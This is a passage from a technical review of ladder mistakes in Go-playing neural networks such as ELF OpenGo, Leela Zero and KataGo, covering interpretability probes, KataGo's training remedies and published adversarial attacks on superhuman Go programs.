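Those errors apply when the test is used to estimate performance on other ladders of the same kind. Two checkpoints are easier to compare because both are tested on the same positions, and the comparison depends on how many answers change. Suppose a later checkpoint corrects four of the 100 original positions and newly misplays ten. Its mistake rate rises by 6 points, but a split at least that uneven happens by chance about 18% of the time. The paper doesn't report how many answers changed.

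Some fluctuation is likely even if the network's knowledge of ladders stays the same. In a close decision, two moves get nearly equal numbers of rollouts, and a tiny change in the weights can change which one the program plays. If 30 of the 100 positions were that close, they alone would make the mistake rate vary with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. They could then easily explain a swing of 5 points between neighbouring checkpoints, but a swing of 20 points would need another explanation.

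### Does the network memorize ladders?

Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks lack the right inductive bias for ladders, meaning that their design makes ladders hard to learn, and that they memorize specific situations instead. Facebook AI Research says in its announcement that the network probably learns ladders by brute force and so needs extra training for each additional length. The test can't confirm either conjecture, because the team did not break the results down by length.

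Distance alone does not explain the model's difficulty with ladders. With 3-by-3 filters, a signal needs 18 layers to travel from one corner of the board to the opposite one. The final model has 41 layers, enough for a signal to cross the board and return.

To follow a ladder, a network must do more than cover the distance, because each move is forced only because of the stones played before it. A ladder across the whole board can last 57 moves, and a network that used one layer per move would run out of layers after 41. But the staircase advances one point diagonally every four moves, so the full ladder has only about 14 diagonal steps. If the path from one step to the next is clear, the ladder has the same outcome at both. The network could therefore start from the far end and pass the outcome back one step at a time, with nearly three layers for each step.

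The difficulty is in learning this shortcut. A convolutional network uses the same weights at every point on the board, but each layer has its own. If early layers learn to pass the outcome back across one diagonal step, later layers still have to learn to do so separately, from ladders long enough to need them, whereas a human beginner learns the step once and repeats it. This would give Facebook's conjecture a definite cause, because longer ladders need additional layers to learn the same operation, and games with long ladders are rare.

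Barratt and Pan (2019), in *Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried to design a network that could handle ladders. They added X-shaped filters up to 39 points wide, so that a single layer covers both diagonals from any point to the edge of the board. Their network, which plays without search, predicted 47% of the moves in its test set of professional games and beat players of 10 kyu, a modest amateur level. They did not test it on ladders or train a version without the diagonal filters, so the filters' effect is unknown. A deep network can also cover the same distance without these filters.

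### Inside a network that can judge simple ladders

The most direct evidence on memorization comes from Du, who studied a 40-block Leela Zero network without any search. Du generated 50 pairs of boards showing the start of a ladder, one with a ladder breaker and one without, and recorded the probability the policy gave to continuing the chase. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, this probability was 39.7% without the breaker and 3.4% with it, so this network clearly takes the distant breaker into account.

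To find which internal signals carry the effect of a ladder breaker, Du ran the network on a board without one but swapped in some of the signals from the matching board with one. Each block of the network passes on 256 grids of numbers, called channels. Swapping one channel in the first five blocks moved the policy 79.9% of the way to its output for the board with the breaker. Swapping the next most influential channel moved it 15.7% of the way.

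The channel registers the breaker about as early as distance allows. On one of Du's boards, the breaker is seven or eight points from the start of the ladder, or about 30 moves of the chase, and the signal needs at least four blocks to travel that far. The first five blocks have only about ten layers, too few to play through 30 moves one by one, so the network must use some kind of shortcut. When Du moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no ladder, the policy changed completely, but the channel stayed nearly the same. It seems to detect stones in a certain direction, while other parts of the network determine whether there is a ladder for them to break.

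This network uses one detector on many boards, so it has not memorized whole positions, but it has not learned a general rule either, because the other three directions have their own detectors. A signal can travel only about 11 points in the first five blocks, so the network needs some additional mechanism to detect a breaker at the far end of a long ladder. Du used only two starting lengths for the ladders, because the network was much worse at judging ladders that had already run for fewer or more moves. Du attributes the failure on longer ladders to their rarity in training, as players almost never play ladders out.

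Facebook's conjecture thus holds up fairly well for lengths and directions, but less well for specific situations. Du used artificial boards and a network twice as deep as ELF OpenGo's, so ELF OpenGo may rely more on memory. Two other studies suggest that ladders are unusually hard for networks to represent. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) tried to detect four kinds of pattern from the internal signals of two Go networks and had by far the least success with ladders. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu and colleagues raised accuracy on ladders from 59% to 80% by changing the network's design.

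### Does the search lose the line?

Facebook AI Research also blames Monte Carlo tree search. It says the method is probabilistic, so the probability of choosing every correct move in a long sequence is low even if each one has a high probability.

The announcement gives no numbers, but if the search picks the correct move 95% of the time, it has about a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of getting 30 in a row right. The table shows how many of 1,600 rollouts would reach the end of a ladder under this assumption.

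| Probability of each correct move | Chance of 30 correct moves | Rollouts that complete 30 moves | Rollouts that complete 57 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 21% | 343 | 86 |
| 90% | 4.2% | 68 | 4 |
| 80% | 0.12% | 2 | practically none |

If a rollout has a 95% chance of continuing the ladder at each move, quadrupling the rollouts lets the same number complete a ladder 27 moves longer. The gain is 13 moves at 90% and only 6 at 80%. This agrees with the test, in which 6,400 rollouts reduced but did not eliminate the mistakes.

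The calculation is a rough guide, because the search follows the PUCT formula rather than drawing each move independently at random. Suppose the policy gives the correct atari a probability of 90% and a wrong one 10%, and the wrong one lets the stones escape. With an average value of 0.3 for the correct move, −0.7 for the wrong one and an exploration constant of 1.5, the search tries the wrong move once in the first 100 rollouts. The correct move gets 99% of them instead of 90%. At 99% per move, a line of 30 moves stays correct 74% of the time, compared with 4% in the table.

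The search can also do worse than the table suggests. Each rollout adds only one position to the tree, so the search needs at least 57 rollouts along a 57-move ladder to reach its end, however confident the policy is. If the network returns a misleading value halfway, the search turns to other moves and may not return to the ladder.

### Seven Leela Zero networks on the same ladder

xela looked at what actually happens in the search by giving seven Leela Zero networks, from 5 to 40 blocks, 2,000 rollouts each. In one position White can start a ladder that works. In the other, the stones elsewhere on the board are different and the ladder is broken.

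| Network | Blocks | Policy for starting the ladder when it works | Same, when it is broken | Rollouts on the broken ladder | Starts the broken ladder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | 239 | no |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | 494 | no |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | 494 | no |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | 1,852 | yes |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | 1,983 | yes |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | 1,943 | yes |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | 4 | no |

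In networks of up to 20 blocks, the policy gives the ladder move about the same probability whether the ladder works or fails, although the 20-block network has more than enough layers to cover the board. Only the 40-block network distinguishes the two cases before searching. It had also trained longer, so its size may not be the reason.

The small networks avoided the broken ladder because of the search. Network 57 initially favoured it, but changed its choice after a little over 500 rollouts. The search succeeded here despite the long line and a policy that was far from certain. Network 45's success is less convincing, because it also avoided the ladder in the position where White has to play it.

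The networks with 10 to 20 blocks failed for a different reason. After White started the ladder, network 116 predicted that Black would play elsewhere and gave Black's running move a probability of 6%. The search gave that move 34 rollouts, which followed the chase part of the way up the board to a position where the network put White's chance of winning at 79%. Because this position looked bad for Black, the search stopped exploring the line before it reached the ladder breaker.

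These networks can misjudge a ladder even when it is almost over. Near the end of the working ladder, network 91 put Black's chance of winning at 69%, but after White's next move it put White's at 100%. So a search that stops even one move early can return the wrong answer.

More rollouts do not always solve the problem. When xela gave network 45 a million rollouts on the working ladder, 967,909 went to an inferior move, which the network still chose, and 13,831 to the ladder. In the same thread, Dave Sigaty tested network 266 after Black had placed a ladder breaker near the upper right corner. The network's preferred reply for White did not repair the ladder. In 1.3 million rollouts, the search tried Black's escape after that reply only three times. Once Sigaty played the escape on the board, the network's estimate of White's chances fell within 2,000 rollouts.

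In Sigaty's example, the search could read the ladder but rarely started, because the policy gave the first move so little weight. Facebook's argument about long sequences doesn't cover that case, or the one in which the search stops because a half-finished ladder gets a bad evaluation. In both cases, the network's errors keep the search from finding the answer. Amateurs ran these tests on a few positions, but they recorded what the search did at each step, which Facebook's mistake rates don't show.

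ELF OpenGo's setbacks after the cuts in learning rate may also have happened because the policy became more confident before it became more accurate about ladders. A lower rate lets the network fit its training data more closely, which often makes the policy more confident. The search then explores fewer alternatives and finds fewer of the policy's errors. Networks 116 to 173 show a similar combination of confidence and blindness. Testing the public checkpoints from just before and after minibatch 500,000 on the ladder positions would show whether the policy became more confident, and whether the extra mistakes came from moves that the search no longer explored.

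### Separating the two explanations

A better test would measure the network and the search separately, using ladders of every length and in all four directions, with equal numbers of working and broken ones. Uberdude suggested to xela moving the ladder breaker one point at a time until it no longer breaks the ladder. A network that has learned to judge the ladder should then change its answer sharply, while one that has only learned that a black stone in the upper right is good for Black should change its answer gradually or not at all.

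The first measurement would use the network's policy and value without search. If the network learns each ladder length separately, its accuracy should drop at lengths that are rare in the 20 million public self-play games, but if it has learned a rule, it should stay accurate at those lengths.

The strictest version of the test would use ladders longer than any in training. The public games probably contain ladders that cross the whole board, so researchers would have to train a new network on a reduced set, for instance one without ladders of more than 20 moves, and test it on ladders of 40. They would have to remove both the games in which players carried out a long ladder and the positions in which a player declined to run from one, because declining also reveals that the ladder works.

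One way to test the search would be to keep the network fixed and add a rule that plays every ladder to its end within a single rollout before the network evaluates the position. If the mistakes disappear, the search was straying from the ladder sequence or stopping too early. If they remain, the likely cause is a policy that sends too few rollouts to the ladder's first move, as in Sigaty's position.

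Even a clear result on a finished network would not show how the weakness arose, because the search's errors during self-play also enter the network's training targets. To find out, researchers could train two networks from scratch, one with the ladder rule in its self-play search and one without, then test both with the search switched off. If the network trained with the rule judged ladders well, its convolutional design could not have been the main obstacle.

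## 2019 to 2022: KataGo's remedies and studies of what Go networks know

David Wu released the Go program KataGo in February 2019, the same month the ELF OpenGo paper appeared. Like ELF OpenGo, KataGo starts from random moves and learns only from games against itself. Ordinary code works out the ladders and passes the results to its network. Wu also changed the network's design and how training saves and selects networks, and some of those changes could make a program's strength steadier.

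### Ladders as an input

KataGo's network receives 18 board-sized grids of zeros and ones, four of which describe ladders. Three of these mark the stones that a player could capture in a ladder now, one turn ago and two turns ago, and the fourth marks the points where a move would catch the opponent in a ladder. Ordinary code can find these stones and moves quickly because nearly every move of a ladder is forced.

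In the first section's example, the grids would mark White's stones at D4 and E4 and Black's capturing move at F4. If White had a stone at Q15, those marks would disappear. The grids therefore show the distant stone's effect at the location of the fight, so the network doesn't have to pass that information across the board through many layers. The grids for earlier turns probably help the network detect that a recent move made or broke a ladder.

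The search also benefits, because a rollout that stops after the first move of a ladder can return an evaluation that already accounts for the outcome. In xela's forum thread, Dave Sigaty gave a 15-block KataGo network the position in which Leela Zero had hardly explored Black's escape in 1.3 million rollouts. KataGo dealt with it in 252 rollouts, only three of them on the reply that Leela Zero had preferred.

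### Global pooling

KataGo's network can also carry information across the whole board in a single step, using global pooling. In the 20-block version, three blocks do this, each reducing 64 of its 256 channels to three numbers per channel: the average over the board, that average scaled by the board's width, and the maximum. Another layer converts these 192 numbers into one value for each of the other 192 channels and adds that value at every point on the board.

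Wu gives ko as the obvious use in Go. In a ko, the players take turns recapturing a single stone, and because the rules forbid repeating a position, each must play elsewhere before recapturing. This makes threats all over the board valuable, and the network has to account for that even far from the ko.

Pooling suits ladders less well, because an average or a maximum measures how strongly a pattern is present but not where. For example, a white stone at Q15 breaks the ladder from E4, but one at R13 does not. The pooled numbers can reflect that difference only if earlier layers have already computed it. ELF OpenGo's network had enough layers to carry information across the board without pooling, so the lack of pooling can't fully explain its ladder mistakes. Pooling also has no obvious connection to the rises and falls in strength between checkpoints.

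### Averaged weights and an easier gate

KataGo's training program saves a snapshot of the network's weights about every 250,000 positions, or roughly every 1,000 minibatches of 256. After every four snapshots, it produces a candidate network from a moving average, in which each new snapshot counts for 25% and the previous average for 75%. The newest snapshot therefore makes up 25% of the average, the one before it 19% and the one before that 14%.

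If the weights of each snapshot jitter independently around a good setting, this average reduces the jitter to

√(0.25 / 1.75) ≈ 38%

of its original size. Averaging should therefore smooth out fluctuations that come from random training steps, though these were probably not the main cause of ELF OpenGo's swings. Averaging can't restore a forgotten skill either, if all the recent snapshots lack it.

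The candidate then has to win at least 100 of 200 games against the network that currently generates the self-play games. An equally strong candidate passes slightly more than half the time, compared with about 2.5% of the time under AlphaGo Zero's gate. A candidate that is 35 Elo points weaker passes about 9% of the time, and one that is 70 points weaker passes about 0.25% of the time.

The gate therefore keeps a sudden large drop in strength out of the self-play games, but it can miss a slow decline. A candidate 10 points weaker than the current network still passes more than a third of the time, and several such steps add up. Like AlphaGo Zero's gate, it also has the weakness of testing against only one opponent. But it added little overhead, because two GPUs played the test matches while up to 24 others generated games. Facebook's gated system, by contrast, kept interrupting self-play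 and training.

Two other features of KataGo's training address forgetting more directly. Its replay buffer grew during the run from 250,000 positions to about 22 million, and by the end held about 9% of all the positions the program had generated, while ELF OpenGo's buffer held 2.5% of its games. The self-play was also more varied. Wu started 5% of games with highly unusual openings, and in 2.5% of positions the program tried a move that the search might not have chosen, so that the network kept training on how to punish bad moves. He expected this variety to make the program more useful for analysing amateur games but to add little to its strength.

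Wu did not train versions without the averaging, the gate or the growing buffer, and he did not measure how much strength varied between successive networks. All three are reasonable remedies for ELF OpenGo's fluctuations, but KataGo's results don't show how well they work.

### What the ablations measured

Wu did test six other changes by training KataGo for about two days without each of them. He rated the resulting networks together in about 147,000 games. The last column of the table gives the factor by which each omission raised the self-play computation needed to reach the same rating.

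| What Wu removed | Elo points lost | Computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point | 190 | 1.65 times |
| Global pooling | 176 | 1.60 times |
| All game-specific inputs and optimizations | 161 | 1.55 times |
| Long searches on some moves and short ones on the rest | 87 | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30 times |
| Forcing extra rollouts, then leaving them out of the policy target | 53 | 1.25 times |

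The factor of 1.55 measures the combined effect of removing the ladder inputs and several other things. In the same run, Wu also removed the grids for stones with one, two or three liberties, the grids for areas that no sequence of enemy moves can capture, an input for whether komi and board size make an odd or even total, and two small rules that shorten the end of the game. The missing liberty counts could account for much of the loss. In Wu's experience, they keep a network from overlooking large groups that are short of liberties but hardly improve its handling of ladders.

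If none of the removed features did any harm, the ladder inputs saved at most about 35% of the computation at this stage of training, and possibly far less. A rating also doesn't count ladder mistakes, so even a run that removed only the four ladder grids would need a separate test on ladder positions.

Each version was trained only once, so chance could account for the smaller effects. In experiments before KataGo, Wu trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their data, and one pair ended up 74 Elo points apart. Those networks learned from existing games, so the figure may not apply to self-play. Still, it is as large as the effect of predicting the opponent's reply and larger than that of the forced rollouts. The top three effects in the table are more than twice that size and harder to attribute to chance.

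The top entry may also matter for ladders. The result of a game does not identify a misread ladder, but KataGo's network also has to predict who will own each point at the end. If it predicts that a chain of 30 stones will live and the opponent captures them, the error shows up at those 30 points. Wu makes this argument for any misjudged region of the board, without mentioning ladders.

The forced rollouts are relevant to Sigaty's position, where the search hardly tried the crucial move. At the starting position of each full search in self-play, KataGo gives every move that has had one rollout at least √(2·P·N) rollouts, where P is the move's probability and N is the total number of rollouts. For a move with a probability of 1% in a search of 1,000 rollouts, the minimum is four or five. That is far too few to follow a ladder across the board, but one evaluation may be enough because the network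 receives the ladder's outcome as input.

### The matches with ELF OpenGo

KataGo trained for 19 days on at most 28 GPUs. Wu then played its final network against ELF OpenGo's final model in three matches of 400 games. The matches used one GPU, and ELF OpenGo ran on Facebook's own program.

| Search per move | KataGo's wins | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 rollouts each | 239 | 69 ± 36 |
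| 9 seconds each | 246 | 81 ± 36 |
| 7.5 seconds each | 254 | 96 ± 37 |

The margins are two standard deviations, so KataGo was clearly stronger in all three. In the timed matches, ELF OpenGo used 16,000 rollouts per move, which took 9 seconds when the GPU evaluated 16 positions at a time and 7.5 seconds when it evaluated 32. Both networks have 20 blocks and 256 channels, so a larger network does not explain KataGo's wins. Wu didn't record how many games were decided by a ladder.

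Wu puts KataGo's training at 1.4 GPU-years and ELF OpenGo's at 74, about fifty times as much. A second estimate, based on the number of network evaluations weighted by network size, gives about the same ratio, though he calls this measure crude. For ELF OpenGo, he had to infer the number of evaluations from the average length of its public games, 1,600 rollouts per move and a 20% discount for positions the program had already evaluated.

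The six factors in the ablation table multiply to 9.1, which leaves a factor of more than five to explain. Wu suspects that several of his techniques help more in longer runs, and that differences in infrastructure and implementation explain some of the rest. He lacked the hardware to rerun Facebook's system for a proper comparison. KataGo also began with a network of 6 blocks and 96 channels, which by Wu's measure takes a twenty-fourth as much computation to evaluate as the final one. The ablations don't cover that choice.

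The comparison is also somewhat unfair to ELF OpenGo, because it counts all the training up to the final model. Tian and colleagues thought that half as many minibatches at each learning rate might have given similar performance. If they were right, the saving over a well-planned run of Facebook's method would still be about twenty-five-fold.

### Solving the problem or going around it

With the ladder inputs, the network does not have to read ladders itself, but it still has to learn what to do about them. Wu's experiments before KataGo, mostly with small networks trained on human games, help separate the two tasks.

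Wu first trained a network only to mark the stones that a player could capture in a ladder. It learned this easily, needing three or four residual blocks for ladders up to about ten points long, which is close to the farthest a signal could travel through so few layers. When he added a block that passes information along the diagonals, the network could judge much longer ladders. The idea behind this block is similar to that of Barratt and Pan's X-shaped filters.

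A network with the same block did not learn ladders when it was trained to predict human moves. Wu's explanation is that strong players seldom start a ladder that fails or run from one that works, so the moves in the games already show whether the ladder works, and the network gains little from checking for the distant stone. He also trained one network on both tasks. It learned to spot nearby captures but did poorly on long ladders unless he accepted worse move predictions.

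Giving the network an input that marked whether a ladder works was more effective than any of this, but the network still sometimes tried to run from ladders marked as working. Wu attributed this to a lack of examples in human games and expected self-play to provide them.

These results count against the simplest version of Facebook's conjecture, that convolutional networks are unsuited to ladders. A fairly shallow one learned ladders when it was trained directly on them, but ordinary training gave it too weak a signal. Self-play might provide a stronger signal than human games, since beginners playing each other start many bad ladders. But both players may misread those ladders, which makes the games unreliable evidence about them. Wu's networks were much smaller than ELF OpenGo's and he did not publish mistake rates, so the experiments don't show how much of ELF OpenGo's trouble with ladders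 came from its design and how much from its data.

KataGo's ladder inputs avoid this question. They are a good practical remedy, though not a new one, since the original AlphaGo also had ladder inputs before AlphaGo Zero dropped them. But they help with only one tactic. In *Go has been un-solved*, Wu compares a convolutional network to a game of telephone, in which messages pass only from neighbour to neighbour. That description still applies to any other long-range pattern without its own input, including the ring-shaped groups that later attacks on KataGo exploited.

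As far as Wu could tell, a program with the ladder inputs no longer mishandled common ladders, but it became worse at certain rare positions. Occasionally it is right to chase stones in a ladder that does not work, because the forcing moves gained on the way kill another group on the far side of the board, as in a well-known game by Lee Sedol. A program whose network has learned that such ladders are bad gives the chase few rollouts and may never search far enough to find the gain. Wu accepted this weakness because ordinary ladders are at least a hundred times as common.

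### A ladder that a later network misread

KataGo still made some ladder mistakes despite its ladder inputs. sunshower (2021), in *KataGo Ladder Blindness*, describes a position from a game between KataGo and Leela Zero. A 40-block KataGo network, then the highest rated of its size, still chose a losing move after more than 500,000 rollouts. The move relied on a ladder several moves later that did not work. sunshower had found the position about six months earlier and waited to see whether further training would correct the mistake, but it did not.

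The last network from before KataGo's training became a volunteer project handled the same ladder correctly. The later, stronger network was therefore worse at this position, as one would expect if networks can lose some skills in training while gaining others. One position can't show that ladder play declined in general, since any two networks will each get some positions right that the other gets wrong.

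One reply in the thread is evidently from Wu, since it offers to consider the position for KataGo's training. It describes the mistake as a misreading of a deep ladder-breaking tactic and "not exactly a blind spot". This fits the limits of the input, whose code checks whether a player can capture the stones by one atari after another. If the defender first has to play a ladder breaker that also makes a threat, the search must still find that move and work out the consequences. Such ladders are much harder than the ones beginners learn, so the networks' trouble with them is less surprising. In the discussion under *Go has been un-solved*, one of the researchers who attacked KataGo wrote that, because of targeted countermeasures, ladders could no longer be used to beat top programs consistently.

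### Looking for Go concepts inside ELF OpenGo

In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Nicholas Tomlin, Andre He and Dan Klein examined ELF OpenGo to find out whether its internal signals correspond to the terms that human players use. They collected about 10,000 games with comments by volunteer reviewers, of which 9,524 were on the full-size board, with 458,182 comments in all.

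The researchers used linear probing. They ran positions through the network, recorded the signals at one layer, and trained a simple classifier to predict from them whether a certain feature was present, leaving the network itself unchanged. They repeated this for every layer and kept the best result. The score is the probability that the classifier rates a random example with the feature above a random example without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

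Some of the features were words in the comments. The probes did best with "pincer", an attack on a stone near the corner, at 0.91. Go terms were significantly easier to predict than ordinary words of similar frequency. "Ladder" was not among the 30 Go terms, but the researchers used their own rules to detect ladders on the board, along with cuts, eyes and walls (straight rows of at least four stones).

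Ladders came last of the four, but this is weaker evidence that networks have special difficulty with them than it may appear, because of how the moves were labelled. The researchers labelled a point as a ladder move if it was a chain's last liberty and playing there would give the chain exactly two, excluding trivial cases at the edge. In the first section's example, White's move to E5 gets the label with or without a stone at Q15. The probe therefore tested whether the network detects that a chase could begin or continue, which depends almost entirely on nearby stones. It did not test whether the network can distinguish a working ladder from a broken one.

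Even the lowest score for ELF OpenGo, on ladders, must have been at least about 0.9, because the four patterns averaged 0.98 and no score can exceed 1. Tomlin and colleagues compared the program with a network trained to imitate human moves, which played at about 1 kyu, a good amateur level. That network averaged 0.96, and ladders were harder to detect in it than in ELF OpenGo. The researchers noticed that it often misplayed ladders, which they considered consistent with the lower score. But the two networks differ in design, inputs, training and strength, so the comparison can't show which difference explains the lower score.

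A high score would not prove that a network uses the information. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) cites a 2022 study of a program for the board game Hex. The program's internal signals marked parts of the board where a move could no longer matter, but the program still played there. Tomlin and colleagues therefore do not claim that the signals they found affect ELF OpenGo's moves. To show such an effect, researchers have to change the signals and see whether the moves change, as Du did in 2023 for ladders in Leela Zero. Du chose Leela Zero over KataGo for *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* partly because KataGo's inputs already show whether a ladder works.

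Probing could still help explain the rise and fall in ELF OpenGo's ladder results. A study of AlphaZero's chess knowledge, which Tomlin and colleagues cite, applied probes throughout training and traced when the program acquired each concept. Researchers could do the same for ladders by training probes on Facebook's 1,500 public checkpoints to predict whether a ladder works. If the probes' accuracy fell after each cut in the learning rate, the network had lost information about ladders. If their accuracy stayed level while ladder mistakes increased, the problem was in how the policy or the search used that information.

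## 2022 to 2026: deliberate attacks on superhuman Go programs

The professionals who played ELF OpenGo in 2018 had five games each, too few to find a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues searched for such a weakness by training a program solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The program won almost every game, although beginners could beat it. The weakness it found also exists in ELF OpenGo.

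### Training a program to beat KataGo

The attacker's network started from random weights and learned much as AlphaZero does, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It trained only on positions where it was to move, because training on KataGo's turns as well would have led it to imitate KataGo.

In an ordinary search, the program models its opponent as choosing moves the way it would. The attacker's search instead took the opponent's replies from KataGo's policy network. The team needed to be able to run that network on any position, but they did not use its weights.

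An attacker that starts with random weights has almost no chance against KataGo at full strength, so Wang and colleagues first trained theirs against an early KataGo checkpoint playing without search. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they switched to a later checkpoint or gave KataGo more rollouts.

The first attacker exploited the scoring rules, under which stones left on the board count even if any human would call them dead. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while behind on that count, and won 99.9% of its games. The team then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games of a new match. A second attacker, trained against the corrected program, exploited a more serious weakness. Its training took about six GPU-years, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

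### The cyclic attack on the board

The second attacker wins by capturing a ring of stones. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo plays Black with 1,600 rollouts per move and estimates its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20, White starts a small group in the upper left that looks dead. Black surrounds it with stones that join into a ring.

From move 74, White gradually builds a wall around Black's ring, leaving it between white stones inside and outside. The ring still has liberties, and for more than 100 moves Black could save it with simple moves that a player with a few months' experience might find, but KataGo, as Black, plays elsewhere. After White's move 189 the ring cannot escape, and Black has lost a game it was winning by a huge margin.

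KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of such a game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned it from the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on the Go server KGS, and also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start.

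### More search helps, but not enough

| KataGo's rollouts per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The drop from 82% to 72% could be chance, but the drop from 97.3% to 72% is too large to be chance. More search clearly helps KataGo, but ten million rollouts is 125 times as many as ELF OpenGo used against the professionals and takes over an hour per move on a fast home computer.

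Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million rollouts and gave it a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five. These positions were unusually hard, because KataGo had already failed in them. With 500,000 rollouts, it found a winning move in eight of ten positions from games against an earlier attacker.

The attacker seems to have learned to set traps that take longer to close. In a sample of games against KataGo with little search, the attacker captured the ring an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save it. When KataGo used ten million rollouts, the average was 8.4.

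### What the attack means for ratings

A win rate of 97.3% would put the attacker about 620 Elo points above KataGo. But when the attacker played over 2,300 games against the public on KGS, it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet amateurs beat the attacker. This non-transitivity is larger than any comparison of ELF OpenGo's checkpoints could have revealed. Nash averaging can detect a cycle of wins among the players in a tournament, but if all of them misjudge ring-shaped groups and none attacks such groups, their ratings will not show the weakness.

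KataGo also became more vulnerable to the attack during part of its training, even as it grew stronger overall. The finished attacker did well against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training and much less well against an earlier, weaker one. The weaker checkpoint played many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. The team's Go expert, who looked at games from different stages of the attacker's training, suspected that the weaker checkpoint did not judge the positions any better than the stronger one.

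### Five wins in 142 games against ELF OpenGo

Wang and colleagues then tested the attacker, without further training, against two programs it had never played. ELF OpenGo used its final model and 80,000 rollouts per move, the same number the prototype had used against the professionals. Leela Zero used up to 40,000.

| Opponent | Attacker's wins | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
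| ELF OpenGo | 5 of 142 | 3.5% | 1.5% to 8% |
| Leela Zero | 8 of 132 | 6.1% | 3% to 11.5% |

The intervals overlap too much to show that either program resists the attack better. Even 3.5% is a high win rate for an attacker this weak. In the online discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a member of the team, a weak amateur who had beaten the attacker, calculated that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top professional would rank among the best 250. The attacker won its games against both programs by capturing rings of stones, so ELF OpenGo did not lose through ordinary mistakes that any opponent might have punished.

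The result shows that ELF OpenGo has the weakness, but not how easily an opponent could exploit it. The attacker's search still predicted KataGo's replies, so its planned sequences often failed when ELF OpenGo played differently. Even among KataGo networks, an attack adapted to one can work less well against another. When Wang and colleagues retrained the attacker against a newer KataGo, its win rate against the older version fell from 97.3% to 56%. An attacker trained against ELF OpenGo would probably win much more than 3.5% of its games, but the team did not train one.

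Other evidence supports this expectation. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread started by RobertJasiek, KataGo's developer, Wu, recalls trying cyclic positions on ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero in about 2020 or 2021. Both made the same misjudgements as KataGo. Wang and colleagues add that people have since beaten ELF OpenGo with the cyclic attack by hand, though they don't say in how many games. This evidence all comes from finished networks, so it is unknown whether ELF OpenGo's weakness grew or shrank between checkpoints.

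### Adding stones that should not matter

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested ELF OpenGo's network directly in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* They added one or two meaningless stones to positions from 99 games played by professionals and Go programs, then checked whether the network made a gross mistake that it had not made in the original position.

The test used a 40-block KataGo network with 800 rollouts per move as its reference. A stone counted as meaningless if it lay in one player's territory and changed the reference network's estimate of the winning chance by at most 10 percentage points. The network being tested failed if its own estimate was wrong by at least 50 points, or if its preferred move lowered the winning chance by at least 50 points when a good move was available.

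The table gives the share of games in which Lan and colleagues found at least one failure, with every network playing without search.

| Program | Wrong estimate, two stones | Bad move, one stone | Bad move, two stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 100% | 70% | 92% |
| Leela Zero | 98% | 92% | 97% |
| ELF OpenGo | 100% | 93% | 97% |
| CGI | 100% | 87% | 96% |

With a stricter limit of 70 points, two stones still led ELF OpenGo to make a bad move in 88% of games. These rates are the share of games with at least one failure among about 600,000 altered positions per game. A network that failed independently on one position in 100,000 would still fail at least once in 99.75% of games. Such mistakes can therefore be found in most games, but they may be rare among the altered positions.

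Three amateurs checked 100 examples and quickly recognised the added stones as meaningless in 90 of them. They could identify all of the network's bad moves as mistakes when it had played without search, but only 70% when it had used search, because the remaining errors were subtler.

Lan and colleagues tested the effect of search on only one program, KataGo, in 19 games. With 50 rollouts, two added stones led to a bad move in 68% of games, down from 100% without search. ELF OpenGo used 1,600 times as many rollouts against the professionals, so the test provides little evidence about its play with that much search.

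Part of the problem was that the network relied on the recent moves in its input, and the added stones appeared to be the latest ones. When the researchers averaged KataGo's policy over two orderings of the moves, the failure rate with one added stone fell from 84% to 58%. Wang and colleagues object that the altered history is unrealistic because it implies that the program chose a pointless move. Lan and colleagues object in turn that the passing trick works only under unusual scoring. That criticism is fair for the first attacker but not for the cyclic one, which actually captures the stones.

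In this test, the network reacts to a stone that doesn't matter, which is almost the reverse of a ladder error, where it overlooks one that does. The examiner would normally reject a stone that broke an important ladder, because that stone would change the winning chances.

### Training KataGo to resist

Wu began defending KataGo in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won only 118 of 2,000 games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 when KataGo used 1,600 rollouts. Wu wrote in the forum thread that KataGo had improved mostly in positions close to the final capture, and that improving in earlier positions would take longer.

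The defence stopped that attacker but not later ones. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it began winning again with the ring in the middle of one side instead of in a corner. Wu kept adding positions to the training, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues kept training new attackers in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough defence. They repeated two steps nine times:

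1. Train KataGo's network on a mixture of self-play and games against the latest attacker, which made up 18% of the total, until it stopped improving against that attacker.
2. Train the attacker further against the improved network.

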